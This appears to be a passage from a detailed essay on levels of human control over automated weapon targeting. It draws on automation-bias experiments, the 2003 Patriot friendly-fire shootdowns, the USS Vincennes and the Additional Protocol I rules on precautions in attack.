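Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised five times with no time limit, then classified ten aircraft with either ten or seven seconds for each. After each answer, a supposed team-mate offered a recommendation, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. Some participants read that the recommendation came from an AI algorithm and others that it came from a human analyst. They also read that the adviser had either undergone extensive testing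 and training or was still undergoing it. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and could not revise their answers.

| Measure | Matched public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed the first answer after advice | 23% of 6,254 trials | 14% of 2,072 trials |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, easier rounds | 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%) | 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) |
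| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, easier rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, easier rounds | 718 of 1,592 trials (45.1%) | 229 of 516 trials (44.4%) |

The rows use different denominators, which makes the results easy to misquote. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all trials with AI advice in the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. The 18.2% and 8.3% come from a statistical model of 870 trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. They estimate how often wrong advice misleads people, which is what most readers want to know. Kahn and colleagues also give lower overall switching rates of 11.6% for the public and 6.5% for the cadets, apparently counted over a different set of trials. The cadets' rate is clearly lower on all three measures, and their rate of following wrong advice is less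 than half the public's.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain this, but say that they cannot prove it. Their model provides little support for that explanation. Being at West Point predicted who would follow wrong advice, but knowledge and experience of AI, attitudes to it, practice scores, age and sex did not. The difference may come from the cadets' training, the academy's selection of applicants, or the cadets taking a task about enemy aircraft more seriously. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

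With two possible answers, the public group's practice score of 52% is about what guessing would produce, so much of that group could barely do the task. Taking advice is reasonable for someone who is guessing. The cadets could mostly identify the answer themselves and needed less help.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they read that testing was still going on (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. In the experiment, advice from the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues still take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life. An officer who hears that a targeting program has passed its trials will probably rely on it more, so whoever certifies the program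 also influences later approvals.

The figures on algorithm aversion are much harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets and the public both rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, far more often than they followed wrong advice. They say they looked at cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are close to the number of trials one would expect with AI advice of any kind. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, that number is about 524, and the paper has 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the paper has 1,592. If about half of that advice was correct, the public "rejected" the correct advice around nine times in ten.

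More likely, the count includes participants who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change because the advice agreed with them. If so, the 45% mostly reflects agreement, and the experiment doesn't show how common aversion is. The comparison of bias still holds. Wrong advice can mislead only people who began with the right answer, and the cadets probably did so more often than the public, so a corrected count would probably widen the gap between the two groups.

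Aversion may still be a danger. Kahn and colleagues say that in 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Cummings instead blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. The controllers had to work this out during combat, and they thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. On her account, the crew misread the machine more than they distrusted it. In both accounts the machine had the right data and the people made the wrong decision, and giving the crew more freedom to use their own judgment would not have saved the airliner.

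The experiment has other limits, most of which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. It tested whether people act on wrong advice, but could not test whether they miss things the machine omits, such as a clinic left off a targeting map. The cadets were volunteers, and none had yet served as an officer. Telling a friendly aircraft from an enemy one by its tail is much less ambiguous than telling a combatant from a civilian.

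### Judging before seeing the advice

Participants in both aircraft surveys gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Sharkey's levels do not specify this order, and under Level 3 the person could study the scene before or after she learns what the program selected.

There is good reason to think the order matters. In the first spacecraft experiment, students without an aid got the critical fault wrong about 7% of the time, while students who had seen the aid's wrong diagnosis got it wrong about 43% of the time. Suppose again that a program proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong. On average, a reviewer as independent as the unaided students would let through less than one of the ten, while a reviewer as easily influenced as the aided students would let through about four. The two reviewers have the same ability, but the second is more likely to repeat the program's errors.

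Judging a target before hearing a machine's suggestion doesn't guarantee an independent decision, because people can abandon their first judgment. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had participants sort images into enemies and civilians and decide whether to kill, and then a robot gave its opinion. The robot disagreed at random. When it did, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their final decisions were much less accurate than their first ones.

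These results differ sharply from the cadets', and the tasks probably account for part of the difference. In the easier aircraft rounds, a participant could compare the picture with a guide and be fairly sure of the answer, whereas Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the images uncertain. People give up a judgment more readily when they can't verify it, which is a concern for judgments about who is a fighter, where the evidence is often weakest.

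Neither research team compared judging first with seeing the advice first, so the benefit of judging first is still an inference from experiments on other questions. An armed force could easily test it by giving half its trainees a screen that hides the program's choice until they have marked their own, and the other half the ordinary screen, with the same mixture of sound and unsound targets for both.

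The value of such a screen would depend on its details. Suppose the program has flagged one of eight vehicles on a street. If the screen shows the officer only that vehicle and asks whether it is a rocket launcher, she already knows that something has drawn attention to it. If the screen shows all eight without the flag and asks which, if any, she would attack, her answer is a real second opinion. The attack still belongs at Level 3, because the program chose the vehicle and the street, but she has more influence on it than an officer who sees only the flagged vehicle. Alongside the rating, an assessor should record whether the officer gives her judgment before or after she sees the flag.

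Recording an officer's judgment before she sees the program's suggestion also helps supervisors. An approval alone does not show whether she agreed with the program or deferred to it. With her first answer on file, supervisors can see how often it differed from the program's, how often she then changed it to match, and, when the correct answer later becomes known, which was right. This takes more time, since every target needs two looks. People may also defend a first answer out of pride when the program is right, but the count of aversion among the cadets is too flawed to show how often that happens.

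### Whether the evidence supports a line between Levels 2 and 3

Sharkey would accept some Level 2 systems but no Level 3 system. Testing that distinction would require giving some people a list of possible targets and others a single target, then comparing how many wrong targets each group refused. None of these experiments did this. The Tomahawk students all chose from the same candidates, with or without a ranking. The spacecraft students who had an aid all received a single diagnosis. The aircraft surveys had only two possible answers, so advice against one was advice for the other.

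The indirect evidence suggests that the difference between Levels 2 and 3 is gradual. Wrong advice does more harm when the program names one best answer, whether alone or at the top of a list. This counts against Level 3, and equally against the common kind of Level 2 system that puts a best answer at the top of its list. How often people accept wrong advice also varies within roughly the same level, from 39 of 40 people who had gauges to watch and a tracking task to do, down to two of 44 students who had seen their aid fail. No experiment has found as large a difference between one form of advice and another.

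It is still reasonable to demand more of Level 3. An officer with several unranked targets has to compare them before acting, while an officer with one target can approve it without thinking. An armed force that wants to use Level 3 should therefore have to test its own operators with planted errors and show that they refuse wrong targets much more often than sound ones. Sharkey already asks for proof of deliberation at Level 2. It makes little sense to forbid a Level 3 crew that can supply that proof while allowing a Level 2 crew that can't.

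Kahn and colleagues describe their work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. The most useful participants for choosing between Levels 2 and 3 would be people whose job is to approve targets. They would need a workload close to that of a real shift and realistic files, in which the sign that a target is wrong is something like a school timetable or a row of washing.

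## Evidence on people who can only veto or watch

Level 3 and Level 4 can use the same program, screen and evidence, and they produce the same results if the officer examines every target and answers every time. They differ in what happens to the targets she doesn't get to in time, which are not attacked at Level 3 but are attacked at Level 4.

### One list of targets at two levels

Suppose a program nominates 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer has time to check 40. She catches half the wrong targets she checks and never rejects a right one. If the 40 are representative of the list, they include 36 right targets and four wrong ones, and she stops two of the four.

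| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on targets she reviewed | 38, of which 2 wrong | 38, of which 2 wrong |
| Attacks on the 60 she did not reach | None | 60, of which 6 wrong |
| All attacks | 38, of which 2 wrong | 98, of which 8 wrong |
| Valid targets not attacked | 54 | None |

At Level 3, the army in this example gives up the 54 valid targets, or nine for each wrong attack it avoids. If they are rocket launchers, some will fire before anyone reviews them. Whether this is worth it depends on what the targets are and who is near them.

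If three people working at her pace review the whole list, Levels 3 and 4 both produce 95 attacks, five of them wrong. If nobody reviews anything, Level 3 produces no attacks and Level 4 produces 100, ten of them wrong, the same as Level 5. A Level 4 system therefore becomes more like Level 5 whenever the list grows faster than the staff.

The assumption that she catches half the errors is reasonable but uncertain. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with their simulated spacecraft in which 21% to 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, so 25% to 79% avoided the error.

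Reviewers at the two levels should also work through the list in opposite orders. If the 40 targets the program is least sure of include eight of the ten wrong ones, a Level 4 reviewer should start with those 40, because she would stop four errors instead of two. A Level 3 reviewer who started with them would approve 36 attacks, four of them wrong. She would do better to start with the targets the program is surest of.

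Level 3 keeps its advantage only if the reviewer may leave targets unanswered. If her commander wants the whole list cleared by evening and she clicks "approve" on the last 60 without looking, Level 3 also produces 98 attacks, eight of them wrong.

### The Tornado

Sharkey cites two Patriot shootings as errors by people who had only a short time to veto, but neither is a clear case of a missed veto. Sharkey also dates them to 2004, though both happened in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. The date may come from the inquiries, whose findings the British and American authorities published in 2004.

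On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing its pilot and navigator. The RAF's Board of Inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that a symbol on the battery crew's radar screen had indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no answer, and launched.

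The crew therefore fired the missile themselves after checking, which amounts to approval and points to Level 3. They had about a minute to decide. The Board thought that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. With a weapon that needs approval to fire, a short delay would probably have saved two lives.

In the Tornado case, the Patriot's mode is less certain than the fact that the crew launched. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. That fits the Tornado, though they don't name it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, gives the fullest insider account. In *Patriot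 Wars* (2017), he blames both shootings on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Level 3 still fits the Tornado case better, because the inquiry says the crew launched.

The Ministry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon was autonomous. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only contact was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew had no wider picture of the airspace, and nobody had loaded the codes for a second identification check that every coalition aircraft used. The first check failed because the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircraft's crew didn't know about.

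The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad. Programmers had based it on the many types found worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have, and the Tornado fit the definition as the jet began its descent. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence. Automation bias can therefore result from a crew following its training.

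### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley explains that they left the batteries' software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could choose a target but not fire at it until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April 2003 the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false report to radar interference. The officer directing the fight from the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

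Central Command's summary differs somewhat. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, although the batteries had made the same mistake. The newspaper reports that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make this a case of approval too.

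The summary's wording fits Hawley's account better. According to the summary, as quoted in NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", two missiles followed, and the way it obtained that status broke proper procedures. An order to change a launcher's status causes a launch only if the software is already set to fire. On this reading, nobody approved or vetoed the attack, and the crews let the system fire without knowing that they had done so.

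The standby arrangement had made a Level 4 weapon work like a Level 3 one, but a single order removed the safeguard for every target at once. A safer hold would let the officer allow fire at one target while still blocking fire at all others. Before she gives the order, it would also show her what the software will do next.

A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, so there was still a chance to stop the attack after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not done so, but Central Command decided against any disciplinary action. Hawley calls the board's criticism hindsight, and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. White's father, whom Navy officials had briefed, said the missiles reached the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. That is too little time for people who believe they are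 shooting at a missile to discover that they are wrong.

### Rare targets and bored crews

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's record in the invasion. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Patriots mistakenly fired on two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But Hawley counts 11 engagements, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a system with a very low error rate can have a large share of wrong targets among the few it selects.

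Those numbers are also a reason it is hard to stay alert. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence school, described the crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate, and Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. On the five-level scale, such a system is designed for Level 3 or 4 but operates at Level 5.

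Hawley has a stake in this account because the Army ignored his 1992 warning about automatic mode. But both official reviews support his main points. The Board of Inquiry criticised the crews' training, and the Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained operators to trust software that was largely automatic and called for more operator control.

### USS Vincennes and human error at lower levels

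People also make fatal mistakes when they make the decision themselves. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people.

The ship's Aegis combat system had identified the airliner correctly, so people often describe the attack as a crew overriding a correct machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita claim only that the crew "did not seem to recognize" what the system had found, which fits Cummings's criticism of the display. If the crew did not recognize the identification, they could not have overridden it. In either case, no program had selected the airliner as a target, so the attack was not at Level 4 or 5.

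The circumstances made the error more likely. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. An automatic mode that relied on the system's identification would not have fired on the airliner, although nobody can know how the captain would have set it that day.

The Navy, unlike the Army, taught its crews to rely on their own judgment. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, even when the system could do it alone. But a 1991 Navy training manual told sailors that if time was short and an aircraft had not given the correct electronic reply, they had to assume it was an enemy. That rule sets the same default as a Level 4 weapon, because the aircraft remains a target unless somebody finds a reason to spare it. The legal default is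 the opposite, since a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian.

Similar mistakes still happen. On 22 December 2024, while Houthi forces were firing missiles and drones at an American carrier group in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the ship fired at a second friendly jet and missed, and targeted a third without firing. Navy investigators called the shooting entirely avoidable. They found that the captain had little awareness of the situation and blamed the error on a pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Keeping people in charge of each launch doesn't protect aircraft if those people lack information or practice.

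### Laboratory work on people who monitor

People who monitor a task instead of doing it by hand lose track of the situation and gradually lose the skill, so they struggle to take over when the automation fails. Psychologists call this out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, and the usual source is Endsley and Kiris (1995). In their experiment, people who had worked with more automation knew less about the situation and did worse when they had to resume the task. The results suggested that a medium level of automation, which leaves the person part of the work, would preserve awareness and skill.

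Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that performance improved with more automation while the system worked, but the amount of automation had almost no consistent relation to how well people coped by hand once it stopped working.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning challenge the best-known attempt to combine such results, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the degrees within each experiment and measured how closely performance followed the ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. Routine performance rose with automation (0.51 on average), but performance after a complete breakdown fell (−0.34), and so did awareness of the situation (−0.29). The harm seemed most likely to appear when a system went from analysing information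 to selecting an action.

That boundary makes it hard to use the meta-analysis against Level 4 in particular, because the program selects the target at Levels 3, 4 and 5, which puts all three on the worse side. The meta-analysis gives more support to a distinction between an unranked list of targets and a program that selects one than to a distinction between approving and vetoing.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that the clear pattern disappears in those four. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear power plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator, with procedures automated to four different degrees. With more automation, routine performance and workload did not change, and the operators' awareness of the situation improved. They accept that the meta-analysis may predict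 results well for simple tasks that students learn in a few hours, but they see no basis for applying it to complex work.

Their challenge is a good reason to distrust precise predictions about soldiers, but a weaker reason to worry less about people who can only veto. A veto matters when the automation is wrong, and only one of the five experiments with professionals that Jamieson and Skraaning compare measured how people performed after the automation failed. That experiment tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of the degree of automation. The result for nuclear operators concerns automation that was working. Those operators are also licensed specialists, whereas Hawley complains that the Army moved Patriot crews on before they became proficient.

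These experiments also differ from weapon use in how the automation failed. In the breakdown trials, it stopped, and participants knew they had to take over. The Patriot that shot down White kept working, so its crews had to notice that a system with no visible fault was wrong, which is probably harder.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels describe complex systems at all. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had trained pilots to use a strict hierarchy of automation levels. Several of those airlines dropped the hierarchy because pilots switch the autopilot, throttle control and other features on and off independently. The same problem applies to the Patriots on 2 April. In automatic mode, they could fire without a person with the launchers ready but not with them on standby, so neither setting alone established the level.

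In one of the few experiments to compare a veto directly with a lower degree of automation, people did better in some respects with the veto. Manzey and colleagues describe work by Lorenz and others (2002), who gave some participants an aid that diagnosed a fault and recommended actions, and others an aid that also carried out the actions unless they vetoed them. The people with the veto spent longer checking the diagnosis, and coped better by hand after the aid broke down completely. Manzey and colleagues warn that the two groups were under different time pressure and that participants improved a good deal with practice, so the cause is unclear. One possibility is that people used the veto period to check the diagnosis because answering early would not have shortened it. An armed force could apply this idea at Level 3 by disabling the "approve" button for a set time.

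### When the target is an incoming missile

Armed forces that use automatic modes have a good reply to most of this evidence. A ballistic missile arrives too quickly for a person to examine it and approve a shot, and a crew that insisted on approving each launch during a mass attack would lose. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that highly automated defences are necessary in such attacks. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little may interfere and let missiles through.

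Evidence from the 2003 war supports the reply. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required batteries to get its permission for every launch, even in self-defence. This was Level 3, with the approver far from the radar. Hawley says ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such a procedure, so the rule in effect removed the Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

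But the reply supports Level 4 only against missiles that leave a crew no time to respond, or that come in numbers that overwhelm it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced one apparent missile and had a minute to respond. Hawley points out that the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. The Army then used the same logic in airspace where many allied aircraft were flying.

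Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would probably not have prevented either shooting. The crew launched at the Tornado themselves, and in White's case the software had reported a ballistic missile. Such a restriction works only when the software identifies the type of target correctly.

A veto can still be useful in these conditions, mostly before the attack starts. A crew that knows when friendly aircraft are due back can switch to a mode that requires its approval to fire during that period, or block automatic fire in part of the sky. The Board of Inquiry found that nobody had taken proper account of the Patriot batteries when planning the Tornado's route home, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. Planners can make these arrangements hours ahead, when they have time to deliberate.

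A crew can automate the tedious checks and still keep the decision to fire at anything that might be an aircraft only if the controls allow it. Hawley describes the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it. The controls on Aegis would allow this division. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, an Aegis crew can separately automate the electronic queries, the identification of aircraft and the removal of false tracks. It can also choose between a mode that alerts sailors to a threat and one that fires at threats within set limits unless they stop it.

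During an attack, a person may be able to judge one exception even when she can't judge every target. Suppose 20 tracks appear and the operator has 30 seconds. That is a second and a half for each, too little to judge any of them. But if 19 come from a known launching area and one comes from the direction of an airport, a display that separates that one lets her spend all 30 seconds deciding whether to hold fire on it. She can also stop the system after its first mistake, which is about all a Phalanx crew can do.

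Armed forces can measure how often crews would manage any of this. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootings to its training and taught crews to question the system's identifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. A convincing trial of a veto would therefore put friendly aircraft with faulty transponders among the simulated missiles, without telling the crew when they would appear, and count how many survived.

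## What the laws of war ask of a person at each level

A weapon's level of human control can help to show whether an attack was lawful, but it is not enough to decide the question. Lawyers, unlike engineers, sort attacks by whom the attacker aimed at and what the attacker did beforehand to check. A Patriot crew that shoots down an allied jet by mistake has probably not broken the rules on distinction, which protect civilians and not friendly airmen. Those rules did protect the people aboard the airliner that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down.

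### The rules, article by article

The table paraphrases the articles of Additional Protocol I that bear on a decision to attack.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 48 | Parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct operations only against military objectives |
| 50(1) | A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian |
| 51(2) and 51(3) | Nobody may make civilians the object of attack, unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting |
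| 51(4) | Nobody may launch an indiscriminate attack, which includes any attack not directed at a specific military objective |
| 51(5)(b) | Nobody may launch an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated |
| 52(2) | An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time |
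| 52(3) | In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use |
| 57(1) | Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians |
| 57(2)(a) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks |
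| 57(2)(b) | Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive |
| 57(2)(c) | Attackers must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit |
| 57(3) | If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least |

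The United States is not a party to the Protocol. Schmitt and Thurnher regard most of these rules as customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty, though they note a disagreement about Article 52(3).

The duty to verify a target extends only to what is "feasible". Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recounts that under one Red Cross draft, planners had to "ensure" that they had identified each target as military. The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol thought this unrealistic and settled for everything feasible, which states have since defined as everything practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An army can therefore hit a school by mistake without breaching Article 57 if it did all it could to check, and can breach the article by hitting a real command post that nobody checked.

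Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces this principle to the trial of Wilhelm List and other German generals. It compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can see and hear that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, with a pilot overhead who can't. The law expects more of the infantryman. An army can't lower what the law expects by showing its approvers only a button, because the article's standard covers information an attacker could reasonably have obtained, and Article 57 obliges the army to gather whatever it feasibly can.

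The treaty also does not define how much doubt triggers the presumptions. Under the Red Cross commentary, planners must seek more information if they have even slight doubt. According to Sari, the British manual applies the presumptions only if the doubt is "substantial", Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". For Schmitt and Thurnher, the test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. If a program's selections of a certain kind are right 60% of the time, then without other evidence the Norwegian test would allow an attack on one of them, but the French test probably would not. Sari thinks that no fixed threshold exists, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do. But a program that attacks without waiting for a person needs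 a numerical threshold, so someone has to set one that the treaty does not provide.

### Who has to comply

At the diplomatic conference, the Swiss and Austrian delegates thought that the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" could realistically cover only senior commanders. But according to the Red Cross commentary, quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020), a very large majority of delegations wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat in which junior officers have to decide. Sari reports that the British manual covers everyone from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, provided the person has some discretion over how to carry out the attack.

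Under the British test, an officer who approves targets at Level 3 has discretion because she can refuse them, so she must verify them as far as she can. An operator at Level 4 has the same discretion until the veto period ends. If that period is two seconds, her discretion is nominal, and the duty falls mainly on whoever switched the system to automatic. At Level 5, the duty falls on the commander who sends the weapon out and on the staff who set its target types and search area for that mission.

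Jensen also counts the people who research, produce, review and approve a weapon, and concludes that this leaves no gap in accountability. That stretches the wording, because an engineer who trained the software three years earlier neither planned nor decided upon the attack on a particular bridge. Article 36 separately requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but reviewers can't verify a target that nobody has yet found.

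Article 57(2)(b), on cancelling an attack, doesn't specify who must cancel it. Sari explains that the drafters treated those who launch an attack separately from those who plan it because the planners' information may prove partly wrong or the situation may change. An operator at Level 4 would have to stop an attack if she saw that the target was an ambulance, even though she might argue that the program had decided on the attack.

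### The duties at each level

The next table shows who can perform each of the main duties at each of the five levels, and when. The entries are inferences from the levels' definitions.

| Duty | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | The person, while choosing it | The person, before picking from the list | The person, before approving | People, before switching the system on; the operator, until the veto period ends | People settle the type of target before launch; the program checks each one |
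| Give civilians the benefit of the doubt | The person, by not attacking | The person, by not picking the target | The person, by refusing | The program, by not selecting; the operator, by vetoing in time | The program, at a threshold that people set before launch |
| Weigh civilian harm against military advantage | The person, before the attack | As at Level 1 | As at Level 1 | The operator, if she has time; otherwise people, before switching on | People, before launch, for every attack that may follow |
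| Choose the weapon and method | The person or her staff, before the attack | As at Level 1 | As at Level 1 | People, before switching on | People, before launch |
| Choose the least harmful of similar targets | The person, among targets she knows of | The person, among those listed | The program, unless the person asks for alternatives | The program | The program, by rules that people set before launch |
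| Cancel if the facts change | The person, while she can still stop the weapon | As at Level 1 | As at Level 1 | The operator, by veto and then by recall | The program, or a person who can still reach it |

The fifth row gives a legal reason to prefer Level 2 to Level 3. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an army trying to disrupt the enemy's command by cutting its electricity. The army may not attack substations if attacking transmission lines is feasible, would have the same effect and would put fewer civilians at risk. At Level 2, an officer with both on her list can compare them. At Level 3, she might see only one substation, verify it carefully and find the expected harm proportionate, though nobody had considered the lines. To comply, the army would have to program the system to compare targets or show her the alternatives. This reason applies only where alternatives exist, but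 it applies even if she has no automation bias.

The Level 5 entry for verification follows Sari in dividing the duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the weapon is about to hit that same target. With the Harpy, people decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals and set how closely a signal must match, and the weapon carries out the rest of the verification. Sari considers this a modest delegation because the signal the Harpy detects is what defines the category of target.

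He contrasts it with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets in images. A pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb, but Sari imagines sending such a weapon to search an area for mobile air defences and artillery. It would rely on learned visual features, which are only a proxy for the facts that make something a military objective. The difference is small for a tank, which is military by nature. But a house becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, which a stored picture of the house does not show.

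### Whether a person must judge every target

No article of the laws of war explicitly requires a person to judge each target, and lawyers disagree about whether the rules imply it. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, its reasons included that a robot lacks the human qualities needed to assess a person's intentions, and that nobody could program it to reproduce the psychological processes by which people judge proportionality. Better technology could in principle overcome both objections, but not the one raised by Richard Moyes, Roff's co-author on meaningful human control. In Sari's summary, Moyes argues that the law addresses human beings, so a person must apply legal judgment to the specific target at the time of the attack.

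*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies to part of the argument about intentions. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so an attacker needs to recognise a white flag or raised hands rather than infer what the soldier is thinking. That is a fair answer for soldiers in uniform, but it helps much less with a man in ordinary clothes who may be taking part in the fighting, because civilians don't have to signal that they are civilians.

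Schmitt and Thurnher reply that people still make the judgments the law requires, but make them earlier. Someone decides how much doubt or civilian harm should stop the weapon, and a commander decides whether those settings suit the place and time. They accept that the longer the weapon operates without anyone adjusting it, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it becomes.

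Jensen thinks the law requires an analysis, and that what matters is whether an attack complies, not how much human control there is or who or what does the analysis. He points out that states disagree. Greece and Germany think the law requires some human control over selecting and attacking targets, while the US Defense Department's general counsel said in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself". This disagreement is good evidence that states have not accepted a general rule requiring a person's judgment each time, but it doesn't settle what the words of Article 57 mean.

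Jensen would forbid states to use any autonomous weapon that can't take the required precautions. He accepted in 2020 that machines lacked human-like judgment, and he thinks that choosing the least harmful target under Article 57(3) inherently requires judgment. His argument therefore allows Level 5 attacks in principle, but in 2020 it gave little support to any that involved such a choice.

Jensen's reading fits the wording of Article 57 better than Moyes's does. The article makes people responsible for verification without requiring them to carry out every step, and armies have long relied on radar and other instruments for some steps. But the article often still requires human involvement. Sari argues that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can, the duty to do everything feasible obliges them to take part, other things being equal. Schmitt and Thurnher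 reach a similar result from the duty to choose weapons carefully. They consider an autonomous weapon unlawful for an attack if a human-controlled one would do less harm to civilians, with no loss of effectiveness and no significant risk to its operator.

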